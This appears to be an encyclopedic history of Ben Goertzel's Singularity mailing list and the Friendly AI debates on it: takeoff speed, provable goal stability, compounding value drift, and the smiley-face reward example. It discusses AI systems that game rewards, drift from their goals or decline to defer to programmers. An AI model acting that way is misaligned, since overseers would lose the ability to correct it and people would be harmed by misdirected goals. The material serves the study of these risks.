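# The AGIRI Singularity mailing list: Ben Goertzel's forum on Friendly AI and the Singularity

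## Where the list came from, how it worked and who wrote on it

The Singularity list was an email list for discussing whether anyone could build machines more intelligent than people, how soon, and what would happen to humanity afterwards. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, ran it through his Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute (AGIRI), which also sponsored a companion list, AGI, mainly for the practical work of building such machines. Subscribers wrote to a single address at the hosting service Listbox, which sent each message to everyone else, and a public archive kept copies.

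Members took most of their vocabulary from a handful of futurists. The Singularity is the point at which machines or people more intelligent than today's humans make the future very hard to predict. The writer Vernor Vinge introduced the idea in the 1980s. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004), Goertzel described inventions coming faster and faster until AI systems do most of the inventing and people have no time to understand one development before the next arrives. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine able to reason and learn across many fields as people do, unlike the "narrow" AI that plays chess or filters spam. Goertzel promoted the term but granted that "intelligence" is vague and that no real mind is wholly general.

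Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for an AI designed to be benevolent to humans and to stay so as it changes itself. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute (SIAI, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) in 2000 and developed the idea at book length in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). Staying benevolent is the hard part because he expected recursive self-improvement, in which an AI rewrites itself to be more capable, then uses its new ability to rewrite itself again. "Takeoff" is the rise from human-level to far greater intelligence, which takes hours or weeks if it is "hard" and years if it is "soft".

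### The earlier lists

People had been arguing about the Singularity by email for years. The Extropians, a list for enthusiasts of radical technology, held a long debate on Vinge's Singularity in September 1998. That same month, a thread titled *Singularity mailing list* announced "superint", a new list on superintelligence and how to achieve it. Another writer in the thread recommended "transtopia" to anyone who would rather discuss how to survive the Singularity. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, announced another list, this one meant for action, and acknowledged the Extropians list as its parent. He approved every subscription himself and looked for people with "time, brains, influence, or money", though he warned that he would relax the standards for a millionaire. The charter ruled out ethics, philosophy and debate over whether a given future was desirable, and referred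 anyone who wanted to discuss those to the Extropians list. Its examples of suitable posts included comments on Webmind, the AI system that Goertzel's company was then building.

Yudkowsky's later list, SL4, allowed room for theory, which the 1999 charter had not. Its name stands for "shock level 4", the top of a scale he had devised for how much future a person can contemplate calmly. Goertzel was writing there by 1 October 2000, when he sent a message with the subject line "Ben what are your views and concerns", which Brian Atkins (2000) passed on in *Re: Pointless Re: Eugene's nuclear threat*.

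### A slow rise or a fast one

Goertzel and Yudkowsky disagreed at that date mostly about how fast an AI's intelligence would grow. In his email *Re: "friendly AI" research* of 24 October 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote that Goertzel seemed to have in mind a Friendly AI that grows more intelligent slowly and goes on working inside a human economy. Yudkowsky thought a very rapid rise more likely. He hoped either to persuade Goertzel of that or to get him to agree that it made sense "to overdesign for that scenario". The case for overdesigning does not depend on a fast rise being probable, because a designer who prepares for one unnecessarily has wasted some effort, but one who is caught unprepared may have no time to correct anything.

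The two men were on good terms. Goertzel, then chief technology officer of Webmind, wrote a blurb for *Creating Friendly AI* that called it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". But he did not adopt its programme, and the 2004 essay shows the approach he had taken instead.

Goertzel began there by separating two meanings of "Singularity". One is acceleration, and the other is a fundamental change in the nature of life and mind, which he called a Transcension. He thought a Transcension could in principle happen slowly, but that a fast one was extremely likely. He also thought humanity's time as "Kings of the Earth" was almost inevitably ending, and he saw two strong options. People could build an AI dictator whose main goal was stability, to keep the peace and stop anyone from creating dangerous technology ("AI Big Brother"). Or they could build an AI on good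 principles and let it modify itself into a vast superintelligence ("AI Buddha"). He tentatively preferred the second.

Goertzel starts with the goal of maximising happiness in the universe, but the best outcome might then be a single unending wave of bliss in which mind, life and humanity have all disappeared. So he adds growth, which he defines as an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns. That rules out the static bliss but doesn't protect humans, who are neither very happy nor very complex by cosmic standards and are, as he puts it, "basically begging to be transcended". He says outright that this version is un-Friendly in Yudkowsky's sense. He then adds choice, meaning that sentient beings should be free to decide their own destiny, even to stay miserable or stagnant. He calls the combination of happiness, growth and choice the Principle of Voluntary Joyous Growth.

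The repair is only partial because choice is one of three quantities to weigh against each other. When two beings want incompatible things, the choice that yields more happiness and growth in the universe prevails, so a human whose wishes conflict with a superintelligence's would presumably lose often. Yudkowsky wanted the design to secure benevolence to humans, which is only one consideration among several in Goertzel's scheme. To address the remaining risk, Goertzel proposed research, above all with "primitive" AIs that would still be far more advanced than any that then existed. He wanted to build ethical principles into an AI's architecture as well as teach them. The experiments with primitive AIs depend on the speed of takeoff, since such AIs would have to exist and stay primitive long enough for people to learn from them.

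Writers on SL4 had already debated the same point in a May 2002 thread, *Re: supergoal stability*. One compared an AI's goals to the weather. People had offered plausible arguments about the weather's stability until research on chaos overtook them. The writer suspected that real study of AI goals would begin only when there were AIs about as intelligent as a chimpanzee to experiment on. Another writer replied that a Friendly AI, unlike the weather, is an intelligence that makes choices and can presumably choose to keep its goals.

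### Bill Hibbard's dispute with the Singularity Institute

The best record of how the lists overlapped is a quarrel that ran across them for three years. On 9 May 2003, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, posted a critique of the Singularity Institute's guidelines to both SL4 and the AGI list. His main objection in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003) was political. Yudkowsky had written that any regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable", and that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were most likely to handle Friendliness well. Hibbard replied that the most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers, and that the corporations and governments that owned the computers would set the AIs' values, not the researchers. Corporations would choose profit, and governments would choose political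 and military power. He argued that only a public movement, and a regulator with an agency to inspect projects, could make them do otherwise.

His technical complaints contributed to this. The guidelines left words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" undefined, so an owner could define them to suit itself. The AI could work out what Friendliness meant only after it had become superintelligent and studied most of humanity. Until then, its programmers would choose the values that guided its learning. Hibbard also thought the Institute's model of intelligence, which was built on Bayesian reasoning, was inadequate without learning from experience. In the web version, *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he wrote that the Institute had asked him to draft an enforceable regulation, and he accused its side of contempt for the democratic process.

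Goertzel joined the discussion on 23 May and said the key point was the division between people who think a hard takeoff reasonably likely and people who expect a soft one. Governments and peer reviewers have time to act if true AI arrives gradually, but not if one project has a radical insight and its system then improves itself quickly. He projected a "semi-hard takeoff", which he did not find reassuring. This was quite different from the slow growth that Yudkowsky had attributed to him in 2000.

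Hibbard (2003), in *RE: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, accepted the framing and took the soft side. He expected the first intelligent machines to be decades away, because nobody was making progress on connecting symbols to sensory experience (a program does not understand "horse" until it connects the word to the sight, sound and smell of one). He expected the Singularity to take further years or decades after that, since even a fast learner needs experience to develop good judgement. He thought political action would come in that interval whether researchers liked it or not. A frightened public would no more tolerate unregulated AI than unregulated nuclear power, so the choice would be between regulation and prohibition, which he thought technically impossible. He did not want regulation yet, because he thought it would be counter-productive at that stage.

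He then answered the objection that rules would slow the honest projects and let outlaws win. Outlaws, he said, would have to hide their computers and staff, while the cooperating side could draw on something like a federal Manhattan Project. He admitted that countries without regulation were "a disturbing problem", and offered little in response beyond the hope that democracies would be richer and develop AI first. He put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation close to 1, but this was a judgement with no calculation behind it. His whole case depends on the slow timetable, as Goertzel had said it would.

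Hibbard continued his criticism in December 2005 with his *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*. He acknowledged that the Institute's newer theory had removed the undefined terms, but objected that it still discounted politics before the Singularity. On 10 May 2006, in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, he complained that a conference at Stanford that week had no speaker in favour of regulating intelligent machines.

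The other half of Hibbard's proposal concerned an AI's values. In a 2001 journal article, he had suggested building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then hard-wiring the result into more powerful machines as their emotional values. Those machines would be rewarded when people were happy, learn to predict what would make people happy, and act on the predictions. Yudkowsky quoted the passage in a draft book chapter as an example of a fatal mistake, and asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard protested, and the June 2006 exchange went to SL4, with copies to the AGI list and two transhumanist lists.

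In *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) first explained why he had singled out Hibbard for criticism. His editors wanted him to quote named people, and most of those who had made similar mistakes had made them in conversation or on email lists, where nobody expects a message "composed in thirty minutes" to meet the standard of a journal. The same allowance is due to everything on the Singularity list. Yudkowsky's substantive argument relied on a much-retold and possibly apocryphal story about the US Army, which trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs and found that it had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would hardly be so stupid as to mistake a smiley face for a person.

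Six days later, in a second message under that title, Yudkowsky replied that telling two things apart and sorting them as a human would are different abilities. In his example, an AI is trained on three human smiles as examples of "happy", with dogs, cats, boats and a car as counter-examples. The rules "human smiles only" and "anything smile-shaped" both fit this data perfectly. When the AI later meets molecular smiley faces, it can see that they are not people, but it cannot learn from the new data which rule its makers meant, and greater intelligence does not supply the missing information. He also argued that correction would come too late. A young AI cannot cover a galaxy with smiley faces, so nobody ever marks that case wrong, and by the time it can, the reward from all those faces far outweighs a few human frowns.

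In his answer of 15 June, Hibbard (2006) said he no longer wanted the AI's recognition of happiness to be hard-wired. In his revised design of 2004, the AI keeps learning what happiness is and is rewarded when humans agree with it. He argued that people agree very widely on what counts as a human, and that a sufficiently intelligent mind rewarded for agreeing with them will learn to classify things the same way. He thought it inconsistent to assume that a system could be intelligent enough to rule the world but unable to tell a person from a smiley. He also doubted that anyone could prove an AI would stay friendly for ever, so he considered "more likely" about the best that could be achieved.

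Hibbard's revision helps, because rewarding agreement gives the AI some of the information that fixed examples leave out. But Yudkowsky had anticipated it. The AI still has to detect agreement through some observable event, and he asked what would stop it from building molecular speakers that chirp approval. Hibbard replied that the AI would understand the human consensus, but Yudkowsky's objection was about what the AI is rewarded for, whatever it understands. Yudkowsky had the stronger argument on this point, though he never showed, as Hibbard kept asking him to, that every version of the scheme must fail.

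### Dates, traffic and members

The AGI list existed before 2004, although Goertzel later recalled starting it and the Singularity list together that year. Hibbard posted to the AGI list on 9 May 2003, and his message linked to an earlier one on the same list, numbered 390 in the archive.

The date of 2004 may be too early for the Singularity list. Message 198 in its archive quotes mail of 6 October 2006, and the writer of message 1267 remarks that it is almost August 2007. That makes 1,069 messages in a little under ten months, or about 110 a month. At that rate, the first archived message would date from about August 2006, though this estimate rests on only two points and the rate may have varied. Either the list began around then, or it had been nearly silent before, or the archive started late. The first seems most likely, and if so, Goertzel ran two separate foundings together in his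 memory when he gave the date as 2004.

A start in 2006 would also fit with other events that year. In *Seminal Singularity and AGI events*, LaBlogga (2006) described two meetings that May, the Singularity Summit at Stanford on the 13th and AGIRI's workshop near Washington a week later. LaBlogga complained that the people involved worked alone, shared no common terms and preferred theory to action. A discussion list was an obvious way to address at least the first two problems.

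The new list covered much the same ground as SL4, and some of the same people wrote on both. Topics included the size of the brain's memory, the date of the Singularity and whether there would be a war over it. Yudkowsky ran SL4 and could remove people from it, as he did with the cognitive scientist Richard Loosemore after a bitter quarrel that the two sides describe very differently. Goertzel seems to have moderated less strictly. In message 1267, one writer calls him confused and accuses other Singularity enthusiasts of building personality cults, and the message still went out. One rude post is weak evidence of a policy, though, and people other than Goertzel moderated the list in later years.

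Goertzel hosted the list and also posted on it. In October 2006 he asked whether members found it implausible that supporters and opponents of the Singularity would come to mass violence, as the AI researcher Hugo de Garis had predicted. Russell Wallace replied that a war between lovers of chocolate and strawberry ice cream was more likely. Another member countered with the example of the Luddites, whom Britain had needed troops to put down.

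Matt Mahoney, who had studied language and data compression for a doctorate, tended to frame questions in terms of numbers of bits. Joshua Fox asked the list for a serious argument that no Singularity would happen this century, and Loren Bergeson replied with an article from *Skeptic* magazine. In message 1267, a contributor called for a crash programme to build an AI and promised a demonstration six months after receiving ten million dollars. In the list's later years, Abram Demski asked a question about one of Goertzel's designs that led Goertzel to revise it.

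Michael Wilson, who signed himself director of research and development at a company named Bitphase AI, had begun arguing about whether an AGI's behavior could be proved before he came to the list. In August 2005, Loosemore's SL4 post *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)* had described an AI's mind as an intelligence with a motivational system underneath, which determines what the intelligence feels compelled to do. That October, Loosemore dismissed talk of proving how an AGI would behave, writing that proofs are for mathematicians. Wilson (2005) replied in *Re: Loosemore's Proposal* that an AGI whose behavior could be proved would have to resemble ordinary software more than a living thing. A year later he defended proof again on Goertzel's list, against Mahoney.

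## 2006: can an AI's good behaviour be proved in advance?

In message 318 of the Singularity list's archive, Wilson quotes Mahoney and answers him point by point. The message has no date, but its number suggests it was sent in early November 2006. By then Wilson had explained on SL4 what he thought a proof should cover.

### What Wilson wanted to prove

Wilson (2005), in *Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?*, wanted a guarantee that the targets an AI works towards will stay within a fixed region however often it rewrites itself. He did not ask for proof of everything the AI will do, which nobody can give, so its thoughts and particular actions could remain unpredictable. He thought the guarantee was necessary because people who feel confident that something will work, but have no technical argument for why, are usually wrong.

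He also separated the structure of Friendliness (whether an AI keeps the goals it was given) from its content (which goals those should be). A structural proof would therefore not protect people from a badly chosen goal, and would help to preserve it. Goertzel's happiness, growth and choice were one proposal about content. Wilson was sceptical of Yudkowsky's ideas about content but supported his work on structure.

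The guarantee required severe restrictions on the AI's design. Every part would have to reason by the rules of probability, and the parts could combine only in ways that kept the overall limits in force. This excluded most of the powerful techniques Wilson knew, because they do not reliably obey constraints. Genetic algorithms, which develop solutions through random variation and selection, were one example. He had come to believe that acceptable replacements existed, but he offered this only as a personal opinion. He thought the scheme could probably work on a machine with unlimited computing power. The critical question was whether it could work on real hardware, and he knew of nobody else studying it. If proof was impossible, he would settle for the best probabilistic methods, perhaps after people had found ways to increase human intelligence.

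### The exchange with Mahoney

In the 2006 exchange, Wilson ranked a full proof first, a hybrid theory second and trust in emergence last. Emergence means that good behaviour arises from the interaction of many parts, without anyone having worked out beforehand that it would. Wilson guessed that Goertzel had a hybrid in mind.

Mahoney replied that a hybrid was still risky, and asked whether "hybrid" meant an AGI with ordinary computing added to it. Wilson explained that he meant the theory designers use to check the machine. With a hybrid theory, designers first prove some limits on what the AI can do. They then calculate, possibly using experiments, that an AI within those limits will probably stay Friendly.

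Wilson saw several weaknesses in the second step. A calculation about the present version of an AI is hard to extend to a version the AI writes. Any real uncertainty compounds with each rewrite, and would soon make the theory useless for an AI in the middle of a takeoff. People also make serious mistakes about probability, even when they use formal mathematics. He was more hopeful about combining formal and informal controls inside the machine, if its designers understood what they were doing. A careless combination could be worse than informal controls alone, because an AI able to analyse and transform its whole design might override the little protection the informal controls gave.

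Mahoney's argument began with an AGI modelled on the brain, with human faults such as poor short-term memory and unreliable arithmetic. A person can solve more problems with pencil and paper, more still with a calculator or a computer, and is even more powerful when controlling millions of networked computers. An AGI in that person's place, Mahoney argued, would have everything needed to start a Singularity. It would program the network to build a more powerful AGI, which would build another in turn. "You cannot make a mistake anywhere along the chain," Mahoney wrote, so the original designers and every successor AGI would have to get Friendliness right.

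Wilson agreed. He added that a machine would have these tools wired directly into its mind and might run much faster than a brain, so AGI would be dangerous even without a hard takeoff. But he took the chain as a reason to prefer proof. In his view, a "seed AI", one built to start improving itself, is risky whatever the method, and designers can only compare levels of risk. For anyone forced to rely on probability, he recommended the precautions in Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). He preferred provable Friendliness if it was available, with many layers of redundancy in case something still went wrong.

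### How errors compound

Neither man put numbers on the chain, so the figures here are only illustrative. Suppose each rewrite has a 0.99 probability of keeping the AI's goals intact, independently of the others. The probability that the goals survive *n* rewrites is then 0.99ⁿ, which is about 0.37 for 100 rewrites and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000. For a 90% chance that the goals survive 100 rewrites, the designers would need a method that fails no more than about once in 950 rewrites.

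A proof avoids this arithmetic because it covers all the rewrites together. If there is a 5% chance that the proof contains a mistake, the chance that it protects the goals is 95%, whether the AI rewrites itself ten times or a million. Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute relied on something like this in his 2011 essay *So You Want to Save the World*, where he took the reliability of formal proof as a sign that long chains of self-improvement are possible. The LessWrong critique *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* objected that a proof of Friendliness might be wrong, and that any AGI people could build would have to depart a long way from the idealised mathematics. The second objection is more serious, because if each rewrite takes the machine further from the model that the proof describes, the risk again grows with the number of rewrites.

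The figure of 0.37 may be too optimistic because it assumes independence. Goertzel (2002) had explained why in *Novamente goal system*, posted to SL4 more than four years before Wilson's message. An AI trying to preserve its Friendliness makes a small error that leaves it slightly worse at judging what is Friendly, then uses that poorer judgement to direct its next rewrite. Goertzel thought such an error almost inevitable at some point. If each error makes the next more likely, the failure rate rises with successive rewrites.

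In *supergoal stability*, Yudkowsky (2002) replied to Goertzel that people who see a mind improving itself as random drift leave out the most important thing, "the forces that make it more than random drift". An AI that is trying to keep its goals may get better at keeping them. For example, if the chance of failure starts at 1% and halves with every rewrite, the goals survive any number of rewrites with a probability of about 0.98. Yudkowsky later described a similar course in *What I Think, If Not Why*, where an AI's values may drift while it improves itself haphazardly, then freeze for ever once it can guarantee its own improvements. He expected the frozen values to be the wrong ones unless the builders deeply understood what they were doing.

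Correction matters as much as the error rate. If a check catches nine errors in ten before the next rewrite, the goals survive 100 rewrites with a probability of about 0.90. Yudkowsky had designed his Friendly goal systems to overcome errors, and Wilson also allowed for repairs, so long as the AI had an accurate description of what its theory of Friendliness was supposed to achieve. But an AI that checks itself relies on judgement that may already have deteriorated. An outside check avoids this problem, though people would find it hard to provide one for a machine far more intelligent than they are. Compounding is therefore a good reason to distrust a method that only works most of the time, but it is not enough to work out how likely a disaster is.

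### Loosemore's alternative

Loosemore thought that proof was the wrong standard for a mind. He made this case on SL4 and made a later version of it on the Extropians' discussion list. In October 2005 he wrote that people might as well demand a proof that no tree could ever evolve with a red smiley face on every leaf. Nobody expects to find such a tree, even though nobody can prove that it could never evolve.

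Loosemore (2006), in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, argued that systems made of many simple parts that interact and adapt often show regular behaviour that nobody can derive from the rules for the parts. His example was Conway's Game of Life, in which moving shapes appear on a grid whose cells switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. He believed no equations would ever produce all those shapes from the rule. An AGI that learns from a real environment would very probably be a system of this kind, so its designers could learn little about the whole from a proof about its parts. He concluded that absolute guarantees of Friendliness were impossible, though there might be "other indications". In a postscript he conceded that he had not shown that every AGI built on probability theory must be complex in this sense.

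That concession is compatible with Wilson's position. Even if most possible systems can't be analysed, an engineer needs only one that can, and Wilson was content to let complex behaviour develop inside limits that he could prove. Loosemore replied that someone should build such a system and show it working, which nobody had done.

Loosemore still had to explain why an AI would be safe without a proof. In his SL4 post of August 2005, he imagined an AI whose only built-in motive is curiosity. It reads its own blueprint and realises that it can choose what to enjoy. Some choices, including indifference, carry a risk that it will eventually wipe out all sentient life, while compassion limits its later choices and avoids that risk. He thought the AI would lean slightly towards compassion and then redesign any rival AIs to share it. The argument is weak because an AI with no preference either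 way has no reason to mind if sentient life disappears.

Loosemore (2011), in *Safety of human-like motivation systems*, made a much better case using the idea of many weak constraints, which does not appear in that post. He described thinking as the work of a swarm of simple agents, each of which keeps adjusting to its neighbours until the whole settles into a fairly stable state. The links between agents are weak constraints, each of which influences the result but cannot decide it alone. The motivational system is a scattered group of agents that push the rest towards certain goals. If an AI starts out with empathy for humans, a bizarre new motive would break a great many of these constraints at once, so the system would return to its earlier state. He argued that humans are dangerous because evolution also gave them selfish and aggressive modules, which a designer could leave out. He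 thought a stray cosmic ray was no more likely to make such an AI violent than to give a person a working third arm.

In another invented example, an AI's empathy rests on 1,000 constraints, and a rewrite damages each of them independently with a probability of 1%. About ten will fail, and the chance that as many as 100 fail is negligible. If the other 990 or so repair the damaged ones before the next rewrite, the errors don't build up. An AI with a single explicit goal has no other constraints to repair that goal if a rewrite damages it.

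The assumption of independence now works in Loosemore's favour, but it is just as doubtful. A rewrite is a deliberate change that can alter every constraint in the same way, unlike a cosmic ray, which strikes one place at random. Loosemore answered that the AI would always want to redesign itself in keeping with its original motives. This addresses the AI's intentions, but Mahoney and Goertzel were worried about mistakes. It is also hard to reconcile with his 2005 view that an AI's final motives were "quite probably not determined by the motivations it starts with". On the AGI list he also argued that a mind with many weak constraints need not preserve its goals, since people can consider rewiring their own drives.

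Another contributor to the AGI list replied that Loosemore's design had no mechanism for making the whole system more efficient. This made the AI safer, but an AI meant to improve itself would need such a mechanism, which could become the single point of failure that the many constraints were supposed to prevent.

Wilson had objected earlier to Loosemore's plan for testing such designs, which was to put different motivational systems into small AIs, let them interact in simple virtual worlds and look for signs of breakdown. Wilson (2005), in *Loosemore's Proposal*, called this "ridiculously unsafe". He thought that searching for a stable design by trial and error would probably get everyone killed, and he doubted that results from small systems would carry over to large ones. Loosemore replied that Wilson had no workable theory of Friendly AI, only armchair speculation. Wilson (2005), in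 a second message titled *Loosemore's Proposal*, admitted that he had no such theory and was not working on one, though he could see the Singularity Institute making steady progress on its precursors. This admission weakens his ranking as practical advice, because even if proof is the best method, it is little use to someone building an AI before anyone has a proof.

Loosemore returned to the subject in an academic paper, *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), which attacked the scenario in which an AI told to make people happy puts them all on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. He argued that the scenario works only if the AI treats its own conclusions as beyond question, which he called the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". In his view, a superintelligence would know that its concepts are vague, its probabilities unreliable and its searches incomplete.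 If its programmers told it that the drip was the result of a design error, it could not consistently answer that it didn't care. Loosemore concluded that even a badly designed AI would notice the contradiction and rebuild itself as a swarm of weak constraints, which would make it safe. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, the version he posted on LessWrong, was more cautious, saying only that the AI would become less unstable and "(probably) safer".

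The answer on LessWrong was that an AI may understand perfectly well what people want and not care. When the programmers tell it that they meant something else, it learns a fact about the programmers. Its plan may still be sound given the goals it actually has, even if the programmers consider it a mistake. So an AI can doubt any of its beliefs about the world and still have no motive to change its goals. If the programmers want it to defer to them, they have to build in that motive at the start, and they cannot ask the finished superintelligence how to do it.

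One contributor to the LessWrong discussions defended weak constraints by arguing that they improve an AI's understanding. Such an AI would connect manipulation with deception, deception with harm and harm with unfriendliness, so it would recognise manipulation as unfriendly even if nobody had written a rule against it. That is plausible, but understanding a concept is different from being motivated by it, as in Hibbard's dispute with Yudkowsky. The LessWrong answer refutes Loosemore's claim that badly designed AIs would repair themselves. It is a weaker objection to his 2011 argument, which concerns an AI that cares about people from the start.

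### Goertzel's middle position

Goertzel shared Loosemore's doubts about guarantees and Wilson's worry about drift. His 2002 text discussed Novamente, the AI system he was then developing, in which every concept takes its meaning from its links to other concepts. A rewrite could therefore change the meaning of the part labelled "Friendliness" without altering that part, by changing the concepts linked to it. For the same reason, an extra goal of never altering the concept would be very hard to enforce.

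Goertzel tentatively suggested human company as a remedy, though he said it was not "a demonstrable panacea". People who often talk to one another tend to keep the same definitions, so an AI living among friendly humans would be more likely to keep a human idea of friendliness. Those humans would provide the outside correction that a self-checking AI lacks, but only while the AI kept paying attention to them.

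In 2010 Goertzel proposed a "steadfast" goal system, which would either keep pursuing its original goals or stop acting. This makes a failure along Mahoney's chain less harmful, since an AI that detects the loss of its goals shuts down before acting on new ones. But the detector and the switch would also have to survive the rewriting. That October, in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, he rejected the premises of the argument that an AGI without a provably Friendly design would probably end in disaster. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) thought that no method was likely to guarantee Friendliness, but that developers could improve the odds without either holding back AGI or pursuing it recklessly.

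By 2020 he was arguing that goals might survive self-modification approximately, if not exactly. An AI could rewrite itself indefinitely and remain recognisably friendly if the small changes to its goals stayed within bounds when combined. But if they all push in the same direction, the goals move further from the originals with every rewrite, and Wilson's objection applies again.

### Training and testing instead of proof

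Today's leading laboratories do not prove that their models will behave well. They train a large neural network on text, then adjust its behaviour with further training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people judge the model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer they prefer. The developers then test the model, including on tasks meant to provoke bad behaviour. This approach ranks below a hybrid theory on Wilson's scale, because it has the experiments but not the proved limits.

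*On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) accepts that such training constrains behaviour effectively, but doubts that it gives a model anything like human motivation. It argues that only living things have real desires, because their thinking is inseparable from the physical processes that keep them alive. It predicts that simulated agents will be prone to reward hacking, or earning the reward without doing what the reward was for. But reward hacking is poor evidence for this theory, because it can be explained more simply by the fact that trainers can reward only what they can measure, which is never quite the same as what they want.

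Developers have used these methods to build very capable AI without a proof of its goals, which settles one of the old questions. Wilson had already written in 2005 that enough brute force might well produce an AI through emergence, and that the Institute would "sleep a lot safer at night" if it could not. Today's networks also look more like Loosemore's swarm than like Wilson's transparent design, although their developers do not follow Loosemore's proposal to build a separate motivational system and leave out the selfish parts.

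A test gives evidence only about the model tested, so it doesn't show whether good behaviour would last through a long series of rewrites. Developers have to test each successor afresh. This testing is a form of outside correction, and it works as long as people can tell a good result from one that only looks good. As AI systems do more of the building and checking themselves, the process gets closer to Mahoney's chain.

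## 2006 and 2007: how soon a Singularity, if at all?

Wilson and Mahoney both assumed that somebody would eventually build an AGI. On 4 October 2006, Joshua Fox challenged the list, in the spirit of a debating club, to argue that any sort of Singularity is very unlikely this century. He knew the objections that the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil answers in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and those of several critics, but he could not remember a well-reasoned article that argued mainly for this claim. He ruled out two easier subjects, whether a Singularity would be bad and whether technology is really accelerating.

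In January 2002 Yudkowsky remarked that Dan Clemmensen was the only person he knew of who expected a Singularity in 2006. Clemmensen replied that the date was arbitrary, since he had simply said in 1996 that it would happen within ten years, but he stood by it. He argued that exponential change is not obvious to most people until it is nearly complete, and that a small group might create a superintelligence without warning through a single breakthrough. If either argument is right, a lack of visible progress is not evidence against the forecast, which could be refuted only if 2006 passed without a Singularity.

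### How large a program is a mind?

Loren Bergeson answered Fox on 6 October with an article from *Skeptic* magazine, adding that it worked as a counter-argument only if the Singularity requires general AI. In the article, *A.I. Gone Awry*, the computer scientist Peter Kassan argued that nobody would manage to program anything as complicated as a brain. The human cortex has about 30 billion neurons, joined by about 10¹⁵ synapses, and he thought a realistic model would need at least ten thousand numbers to describe each synapse. Biologists had studied the roundworm *C. elegans* for about forty years and mapped its roughly 300 neurons, yet nobody had built a working computer model of them.

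Kassan then used this to estimate the size of the software. If each synapse took only one line of code, the program would be 25 million times as long as Microsoft Windows, which he put at 40 million lines. It would contain some 20 trillion errors. Large software projects fail more often than small ones, so he judged the probability of completing this one to be "effectively zero".

Mahoney replied to the list that Kassan was measuring the wrong thing. Mahoney misreported the calculation as one line of code for each of 10¹¹ neurons, which makes the program ten thousand times shorter than the one Kassan described. But his objection is to the method of counting, so it applies to both versions.

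Mahoney first pointed to the Hopfield model, a simple mathematical model of how a network of neurons stores patterns. Each synapse in it holds about one bit, whereas Kassan wanted thousands of numbers per synapse. Many synapses store nothing a person has learned, because they only pass signals along or duplicate other synapses in case of damage. Neural networks also correct themselves through feedback, as a good amplifier does, so they work much the same despite noise and dead cells. Mahoney thought modelling every synapse in detail was like simulating a computer one transistor at a time.

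For the total, Mahoney relied on the psychologist Thomas Landauer's estimate that human long-term memory holds about 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes. He checked this against reading, using Claude Shannon's estimate that English carries about one bit of information per character. The check supports Landauer's figure, since someone who reads 250 words a minute for two hours a day takes in 10⁹ bits in about fifteen years. The check covers only what people learn through language, though, and Mahoney admitted that they learn a good deal in other ways.

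His second estimate was for the program that a brain starts with, before it has learned anything. This program cannot be larger than the DNA that describes it. Human DNA has about 3 × 10⁹ base pairs, and each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record:

3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits.

That is 750 megabytes. At 30 characters a line it comes to 25 million lines of code, which is shorter than Kassan's figure for Windows. About 98% of the DNA does not code for proteins, and leaving that out gives

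0.02 × 6 × 10⁹ = 1.2 × 10⁸ bits,

or half a million lines. Mahoney went further still and put the true figure nearer 10⁶ bits, about 4,000 lines, on the grounds that genes come in multiple copies, many mutations have no effect and most genes serve other parts of the body. He gave no calculation for this last step, which shrinks the program by another factor of 120, so it is a guess.

Only the first of these numbers is a real upper limit. Some noncoding DNA controls when and where genes are active, which matters a great deal in building a brain, so the 98% can't all be ignored. Even the first number is based on the assumption that DNA contains all the information needed. DNA works inside a living cell, and a programmer might have to write code for some of what chemistry does there.

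Still, the limit is enough to answer Kassan's argument from size. The genetic specification of a brain takes up less space than a large software company's operating system, so length alone does not make the task hopeless. But someone must still find the program. A million bits can be arranged in about 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ ways, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find an arrangement that works. The finished program must also learn, and the data and computing time this takes cannot be determined from the program's length.

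Kassan himself allowed that the program might be fairly simple, with all the complexity in the data, but he thought the distinction unimportant. It matters because programmers have to write a program themselves, while a machine can collect data by learning. Mahoney agreed with Kassan that AI built from hand-written rules had failed, and concluded that a successful system needed "a machine learning component and a rich source of data to learn from". He still held this view later, when he wrote on the AGI list that AI based on logic was probably not a cheaper route to AGI.

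### A Singularity in 2009

In late July 2007, ten months after Fox's challenge, Alan Grimes used the same limit on the brain's complexity to support a much bolder claim. In message 1267, which a reply in the archive quotes under his name, he put the middle of the "singularity window" as early as 2009, or 2012 at the most pessimistic. He added that "we could literally be hours away from a hard takeoff".

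Grimes argued that the brain's design must be fairly simple, because humans have only about 30,000 genes and perhaps as many regulatory sequences. The parts that carry specific inherited behaviour, such as the hypothalamus and the amygdala, are small and specialised. The cortex and the main structures connected to it are highly regular, which he took to mean that they start out almost blank and learn nearly everything by one general method. He concluded that every AI would be a pattern-matching machine at its core, and that whoever had the right pattern-matching algorithm would have most of an AGI.

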